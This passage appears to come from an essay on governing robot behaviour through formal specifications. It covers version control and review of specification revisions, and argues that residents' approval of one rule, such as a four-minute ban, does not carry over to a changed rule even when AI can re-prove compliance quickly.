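Dantas and colleagues also advise keeping specifications under version control, with testing and peer review. Each revision then needs its own number, a note of what changed, and the names or roles of those who approved it. AI may soon let developers redo the proof overnight, but residents will still need time to consider a new rule. Their approval of the four-minute ban does not cover a longer one, even if the developer can quickly prove that the robot obeys it.
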